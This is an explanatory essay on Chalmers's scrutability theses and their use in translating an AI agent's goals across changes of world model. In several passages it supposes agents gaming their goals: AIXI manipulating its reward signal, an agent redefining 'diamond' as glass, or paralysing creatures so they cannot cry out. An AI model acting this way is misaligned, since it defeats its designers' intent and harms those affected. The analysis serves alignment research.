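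Chalmers uses generalized scrutability to construct the scenarios themselves. He calls a sentence epistemically complete if it is epistemically possible and leaves no question open, meaning that if another sentence is a priori consistent with it, that other sentence's negation is not. Such a sentence may have to be infinitely long. A scenario is a group of complete sentences that all imply one another. If generalized scrutability holds, each group contains a sentence in the compact vocabulary, and that sentence serves as the scenario's canonical description.

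The primary intension of a sentence is a function from scenarios to truth-values. If D is the canonical description of a scenario, the primary intension of M has these values there:

- true, if D ⊃ M is a priori;
- false, if D ⊃ ¬M is a priori.

If D did not settle M's truth value, the function would have a gap, so the construction requires a priori scrutability in every scenario. Vague sentences may need a third value. Words have primary intensions too. A name's intension, for example, picks out an individual in each scenario.

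Carnap proposed a similar test, in which one describes possible cases to a speaker and asks whether a word applies. Donaldson explains that Chalmers asks what the speaker should answer rather than what she would answer, since people make mistakes. The results can still differ between speakers. In an example from *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (Chalmers 2011), one person uses "Bill" and "William" interchangeably, while another learned the names separately and has to discover that they belong to the same man. "Bill is William" may be a priori only for the first person.

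### Water in two scenarios

Suppose the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and rivers around Anna is H2O in one scenario and XYZ in another. The canonical descriptions of these scenarios specify the liquid's composition, look and taste, and where Anna is, but do not contain the word "water". Given the second description, Anna can reason that the liquid around her is XYZ, and therefore that water is XYZ, without knowing which scenario is actual.

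| Sentence | H2O scenario | XYZ scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Water is H2O | True | False |
| Water is XYZ | False | True |
| There is water in the lakes | True | True |
| H2O is H2O | True | True |

"Water is H2O" and "H2O is H2O" are both true in our world but have different intensions. This explains why only the first was a discovery, since before chemistry nobody could rule out the XYZ scenario.

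In this example, Anna considers what is true if the lakes turn out to hold XYZ. She could also ask what would have been true if they had held XYZ instead of H2O. On the view that Kripke and Putnam made standard, water would still have been H2O, and the lakes would have held something else. Chalmers calls the function that captures this second kind of judgment the secondary intension. "Water is H2O" is true in some scenarios and false in others, but its secondary intension is true in every possible world where there is water.

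The example also shows which words a canonical description should avoid. An expression is Twin-Earthable if a duplicate of the speaker, alike in functioning and experience, could use it for something different without deferring to anyone. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, because Anna's duplicate in a world of XYZ would use it for XYZ. "Friend" and "cause" plausibly are not. "Charge" may be Twin-Earthable too. If it is, the canonical descriptions cannot simply use the vocabulary of P, and would have to mention a property that plays a certain role in physics.

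### Why conditional scrutability is too weak here

Conditional scrutability lets a reasoner use what she has learned, and this would distort the intensions. An astronomer who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus also knows the material conditional from any scenario to "Hesperus is Phosphorus", because she knows that its second part is true. This holds even for a scenario in which the evening star and the morning star are different planets. If knowing this conditional were enough, the sentence would be true in every scenario for her, and the two names would have the same sense. Chalmers's theory could then not explain what astronomers discovered.

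Conditional credence avoids this result, since if she supposes there are two planets, she should conclude that the names refer to different ones. But she then has to set aside what she knows about Venus. If she keeps other background beliefs, they may still affect her judgments about unfamiliar scenarios. A farmer in 1700 with different beliefs might judge the same scenario differently, even if he understood "water" just as she does. The word would then differ in sense for them only because they had learned different things about the world, a difference that a priori scrutability excludes.

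Donaldson reports that Chalmers also requires certainty here, counting a sentence as epistemically possible unless its negation is conclusively a priori. Without this requirement, the elaborate joke that could have misled Aurel about the Sydney opera house might not count as a scenario, and the senses of words could not reflect that possibility. Chalmers's theory of sense therefore requires conclusive a priori scrutability in every scenario, which is much more than his arguments about lakes and trees can establish by themselves.

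### From the fundamental truths alone

Fundamental Scrutability is the thesis that all truths are scrutable from the metaphysically fundamental truths plus indexical truths. It is stronger than the thesis about PQTI in a different way, because truths about experience can be included in PQTI if a reasoner needs them, but belong in this base only if experience is fundamental.

Chalmers's argument for it, which he summarises in *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding* (2012), uses the notion of a super-rigid expression. Roughly, such an expression picks out the same thing in every scenario and in every possible world. "Water" is not super-rigid, because it picks out XYZ in some scenarios. Suppose that the fundamental truths necessitate all others, and that super-rigid expressions can state them. The argument then has two further premises:

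1. A sentence made up of super-rigid expressions is necessary if and only if it is a priori.
2. All truths are a priori scrutable from super-rigid truths plus indexical truths.

Let F be the fundamental truths and M any super-rigid truth. F ⊃ M is necessary, so by the first premise it is a priori. F therefore implies all super-rigid truths, and by the second premise these, together with the indexicals, imply all other truths. Some theists reject the first premise because they think God exists necessarily but nobody can know this a priori. Type-B materialists have to reject one of the premises, since they hold that physical truths necessitate truths about experience without implying them a priori.

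*No Path from Modal Rationalism to Fundamental Scrutability* (Bradley 2024) sets out and criticises a quicker argument that Gabriel Rabin offered in 2020. Rabin's first premise is that an ideal reasoner could describe every possible world completely. His second is that any two worlds that differ also differ at the fundamental level. He imagines giving an ideal reasoner, Athena, the fundamental truths of one world. She can find a full description that includes those truths, and by the second premise only one possible world fits them. Rabin concludes that she can work out all the other truths about that world.

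Bradley replies that Athena may not know which full description is the possible one. Suppose that the firing of certain nerve fibres necessitates pain, but nobody can know this a priori. Athena can then write one description with firing and pain, and another with firing but no pain. She knows that only one describes a possible world, but she cannot work out which one by a priori reasoning.

Rabin could strengthen either premise, by claiming that no two *epistemically* possible worlds share a fundamental level and differ elsewhere, or that Athena can tell a priori whether any given complete description in suitable vocabulary is possible. Bradley answers that type-B materialists would reject both claims. Bradley is sympathetic to Fundamental Scrutability and objects only to this argument for it. His objection seems right, so Rabin's argument needs a link between necessity and the a priori much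 like the one in Chalmers's first premise. Neither argument is likely to persuade someone who doubts that link.

Even if Fundamental Scrutability is true, finding a small base does not show which truths are fundamental. Suppose two truths, p and q, are fundamental and together imply all truths. The truths "p" and "p if and only if q" also imply all truths, and neither is redundant, but the second is not fundamental.

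### The versions and their uses

Chalmers matches several of these theses to particular applications. Three of them differ from the general a priori thesis mainly in their base. Narrow Scrutability allows only expressions that are not Twin-Earthable. Nomic Scrutability uses truths about laws and causes, plus T and I. Structural Scrutability uses only the vocabulary of logic, laws, causation and fundamentality.

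| Version | Relation | Scope | Range | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential, from the nonlocal part of PQI | Inferential | Nonlocal ordinary truths | Actual world | Restating Laplace's claim about what a demon could come to know |
| Conditional, from PQTI | Conditional | All truths | Actual world | Explaining how words keep or change their meaning when beliefs change |
| A priori, from PQTI | A priori | All truths | Actual world | Explaining ordinary phenomena in terms of physics and experience |
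| Generalized | A priori | All epistemically possible sentences | Every scenario | Defining senses like Frege's |
| Narrow | A priori | All truths | Actual world | Defining a kind of thought content that does not depend on the thinker's surroundings |
| Nomic | A priori | All truths | Actual world | Answering scepticism about the external world |
| Structural | A priori | All truths | Actual world | Supporting the view that science describes the structure of the world |
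| Fundamental | A priori | All truths | Actual world; every possible world in Rabin's version | Arguing against materialism about consciousness |

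## Which version a scheme for translating an AI's goals would need

Scrutability has a practical counterpart in the design of artificial agents. Suppose programmers state an agent's goal in terms of one model of the world, and the agent later adopts a better model. To keep pursuing the goal, it has to work out what the old terms apply to in the new model.

### How a goal can lose its meaning

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that does not include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

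Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead of producing those effects.

His own method translates the goal. Let U₀ be the utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the old model. A map φ links each state s of the new model to the old states t, with probabilities. The value of a new state is then

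U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t).

De Blanc chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible.

He tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and then discovers there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs sends each end to the matching end and divides the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. If the goal was to stand at the right end, the translated goal is the same.

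Other goals would be less clear. If the goal were to stand in the third place from the left, de Blanc's map would give the fourth place a value of 1, the middle place 0.496 and the others 0, so the agent would go to the fourth place. That is correct if the programmers meant "next to the right end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both phrases described the same place in the old model, and the method compares only the structures of the two models, so it cannot determine which one the programmers meant, although a reasoner who grasped the concept in the goal could.

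### Diamonds without basic carbon atoms

*Ontology identification*, an article on the LessWrong forum, uses the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems easy to define. One can measure diamond by counting every carbon atom that has covalent bonds to four others. The article describes a hypothetical version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, with carbon as one of the basic kinds.

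Our universe is not made of classical atoms, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. To explain the results of quantum experiments, the agent would conclude that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

An agent that considers quantum hypotheses can still choose the wrong plan if its utility function counts only basic carbon atoms. Suppose it has a credence of 0.999 in a quantum model and 0.001 in an atomic one. Plan A would produce a million kilograms of diamond if the quantum model is right, and plan B would produce one kilogram if the atomic model is right. Each would produce nothing otherwise. The old utility function gives no value to anything in a quantum universe, so plan A has an expected value of 0 and plan B has 0.001, and the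 agent chooses B. If it instead identified carbon atoms with atoms whose nuclei have six protons, plan A would have an expected value of 999,000.

The article calls this step utility rebinding and treats finding a general formula for it as an open problem. Chalmers developed his theses for other purposes, and neither de Blanc nor the article discusses scrutability, so matching his versions to the needs of such an agent extends his work. The agent needs conditionals of the form "if the world is as the new model describes, then this is a diamond", and which version of scrutability it needs depends on how it uses them.

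### An agent that already believes the new model

Let N describe the world in terms of quantum fields, and let M be "there is a diamond in this drawer". A scheme for translating an AI's goals needs inferential scrutability, because an AI that has come to believe N must be in a position to know M. The AI can use N to examine the stones that jewellers have called diamonds, find the structure they share, and check whether the stone in the drawer has it too.

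This is enough for an agent that only wants to know how much diamond there is now. An agent that makes diamonds also has to consider the future, which depends on its actions. If N were a complete description that included the future, the agent would run into the same paradox of prediction as Laplace's demon.

### Comparing plans and rival theories

A planner has to evaluate outcomes it does not expect and theories it does not believe. It therefore needs conditional scrutability, since it has to be able to suppose that a model is correct and work out what would then count as diamond.

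Supposing that a theory is true requires different treatment from supposing that a plan is carried out. If the hard, clear stones in the world's mines turned out to be made of some element other than carbon, diamond would be made of that element. But a plan might replace every diamond with glass and teach everyone to call the glass "diamond". If the agent treated the result as a theory about what diamonds are, it would find glass wherever it looked for samples and conclude that diamond was glass. It could then achieve its goal by changing how people use the word.

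To avoid this mistake, the agent should first work out what diamond is if a given theory is true, and then look for that substance in the outcome of each plan. The two steps differ in the same way as Chalmers's primary and secondary intensions. Conditional scrutability covers the first step. For the second, the agent also needs the theory's predictions about what each plan would cause.

### A guarantee before training

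Designers may want to know that a goal will survive a change of model before they know what the agent will learn. Conditional scrutability does not give them this assurance, because it lets the agent use background knowledge. One agent may recognise diamonds in N only because it has learned that stones that behave alike in every test usually have the same composition. Another agent with the same goal may accept N but not know what to make, because it never learned this. If the conditional from N to M is a priori, such differences in evidence do not matter to an ideal reasoner with the concept of diamond.

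The designers need less than Chalmers does in one respect. If some body of evidence, E, is required, they can give it to every agent, and then only "if N and E, then M" has to be a priori. Heck's objections concern whether Chalmers can remove E, which the designers have no reason to do.

The designers' base need not be compact either. E could include photographs and measurements of every stone in a museum, with labels stating which are diamonds. Chalmers could not use such a base to show that truths about diamonds follow from truths of other kinds. The designers would still learn something useful from it, because the agent has to apply the concept of a diamond to new stones, which N describes in terms of quantum fields.

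### A model that nobody has foreseen

The tutorial on *ontology identification* describes the general problem as loading a goal into an agent whose representation of the world will probably change in ways its developers did not foresee. Programmers who knew about atoms but not nuclei could not have written a rule that identifies carbon by its six protons. Today's programmers could, but physicists may discover something that underlies quantum fields.

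These designers need a generalized version of scrutability, which says that a full enough description of the world would settle what counts as diamond, however the world turned out. They can ignore scenarios that no agent would ever take seriously, so their version can cover fewer scenarios than Chalmers's thesis does.

But they also need a way to interpret the agent's model, which his thesis does not provide. Chalmers considers descriptions in a vocabulary that the reasoner understands, whereas an agent's model may have no such vocabulary. AIXI's hypotheses, for example, are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. Even if one of them simulates every atom in detail, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. *Ontology identification* therefore suggests restricting agents to more transparent models, such as ones that represent causes explicitly, so that a program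 could search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

A mathematical result in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell 2025) comes closer to a guarantee about unforeseen models. In its setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between these parts with a latent variable, a quantity they do not observe directly. Given the value of either variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.

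Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if X₁ alone is enough to work out the value of her variable, and so is X₂ alone.

The condition is sufficient because Bob's variable must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share. If each part reveals the value of Alice's variable, that value is shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each.

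Their standard example is the temperature of a gas, which someone can estimate accurately from any fairly large portion of the gas. The crystal structure of a diamond seems similar, because either half of the stone reveals it. By the same reasoning, any model that fully explains what the two halves have in common must contain the information that the stone is diamond.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol has no idea how biased a coin is, and flips it 1,000 times to see whether heads or tails is more common. A second batch of 1,000 flips would leave her with, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. So the coin's bias determines which side was more common in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

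Like generalized scrutability, this result covers models that nobody has thought of yet, and Wentworth and Lorell apply it to future scientific theories. But the old and new models must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and suitable variables do not always exist. It is unclear whether there is a suitable variable for a concept such as suffering.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of concept formation extends the idea to systems of concepts. *Condensation* compares a good system to a set of reference notebooks that lets a clerk answer any combination of questions while fetching as little text as possible. Eisenstat proved that agents who organise the same information nearly as efficiently as possible have approximately equivalent concepts.

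According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, even in the ideal case the equivalence holds for a concept taken together with the more general ones above it. An agent's closest equivalent of "diamond" might therefore be spread over several concepts, such as one for crystals in general and one for this particular crystal. New concepts also need not be definable in terms of old ones, but this doesn't prevent the agent from translating a goal, because it only has to recover the old concept from the new model.

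### What the agent can do without

Chalmers's theses concern all truths, but an AI that makes diamonds only needs the truths about diamonds to be scrutable. It doesn't need truths about kangaroos or the continuum hypothesis to follow from its model unless they affect its plans. A goal such as "protect people" requires many more truths to be scrutable, because whether something is a person may depend on truths about minds, bodies and morality.

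The agent also does not need certainty. It can act on 99 per cent confidence that a stone is diamond. It can even misclassify some things without harm. For example, only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, so whether it counts makes almost no difference to the amount of diamond in a natural stone.

But small errors can matter greatly to an agent that searches for the best plan. Suppose its translation of "diamond" is right about 999 of 1,000 materials but wrongly includes a cheap kind of glass. If its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, it will make that glass instead. The translation therefore has to be accurate for anything the agent might choose to make, not only for things that already exist.

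*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* attributes a pessimistic view of this problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, AI systems' concepts become more alien as the systems become more powerful, and any translation of human goals will fail once such a system pursues them hard enough. The glass example shows how a translation could fail, but not that every translation must. The danger is also smaller for a modest goal, such as making one diamond ring, because the agent has less reason to look for extreme plans.

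### What the agent lacks

In other respects, the agent's task is harder than that of Chalmers's ideal reasoner, because PQTI describes the whole world and an agent's model is incomplete. Missing information about a locked vault only makes the agent unsure how many diamonds are inside. The problem is more serious if the model omits a distinction that the goal depends on. For example, an agent might start grouping all clear stones together to save memory. It could then no longer tell which were diamonds, even though its theory of physics had not changed.

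*Ontology identification* predicts that agents with limited computing power would run into the problem in this way long before they discovered new physics. Such an agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms only when doing chemistry, and its goal would have to apply at each level.

The agent's model may also leave out experience. This hardly affects the goal "make diamonds", because the agent can identify diamonds by their structure. But if the goal is "prevent suffering", a model without the phenomenal truths, Q, doesn't settle which creatures suffer, however well the agent reasons, unless type-A materialists are right. Designers could add laws that connect physical states with experiences, but nobody has established what those laws are. They could instead use a behavioural test, such as whether a creature cries out, but the agent could then meet the goal by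 paralysing the creature so that it can't cry out.

An agent can also never know a that's-all clause, because its observations cannot rule out things that leave no trace. This hardly matters to the diamond-making agent, which can count the diamonds it finds. But "nobody is suffering" is a negative truth, so an agent with this goal could reduce the suffering it knew about without ever being certain that none remained.

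Finally, a real agent has limited time and memory, so it would have to use approximations to identify a diamond in a description of quantum fields. Each approximation could introduce errors like the one about glass.

### From an existing answer to the agent's own answer

If truths about diamonds are scrutable from N, there is a correct translation that an ideal reasoner with the concept of a diamond could find. A particular AI may still lack the concept, fail to find the translation, or not use it to choose its actions.

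Whether AI systems develop similar concepts is partly an empirical question. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, their internal representations become more alike and approach a shared model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues defend a narrower claim. They find growing agreement about which items are close neighbours, as when two models both place diamond near graphite, but the growth in a broader measure of similarity largely disappears after they calibrate the measurements.

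Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace such disagreements partly to researchers' different standards of similarity. By the standard in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement between vision and language models extends beyond close neighbours and generally increases with the models' capacity.

Similarity between models does not always come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On one measure of similarity, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the models' shared design. The trained models also agreed more in how they represented a problem than in how they reasoned about it.

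For an agent that makes plans, the most relevant models are those that predict the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in these models as largely unexplored.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even a close match between two models would not establish what their representations are about. Both models might have a category that includes every diamond they have encountered but also some glass. Wentworth and Lorell likewise accept that agents who share a concept still face the hard task of finding out which word refers to it.

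An agent could do all this work and still not make diamonds. It might correctly answer every question about which stones are diamonds while its utility function still counted basic carbon atoms. Its designers would have to connect the utility function to the agent's answers, and a scrutability thesis gives no reason to expect this connection to form by itself.

The concept of diamond may also leave some cases unsettled. If it is indeterminate whether a crystal of pure carbon-14 is diamond, that does not threaten scrutability, but the agent still has to decide whether to make such crystals. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether chimpanzees count as people when deciding how much to care about them. Someone could know everything about chimpanzees' brains and abilities and still have to make a moral judgment.

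The agent could ask its programmers about such cases. But if its instructions describe them in terms of the old model, it first has to identify them in the new one, and it needs indexical information to know which people in that model are its own programmers. If its instructions say that programmers are made of carbon atoms and it has failed to translate "carbon", it may conclude that there are no programmers to ask.
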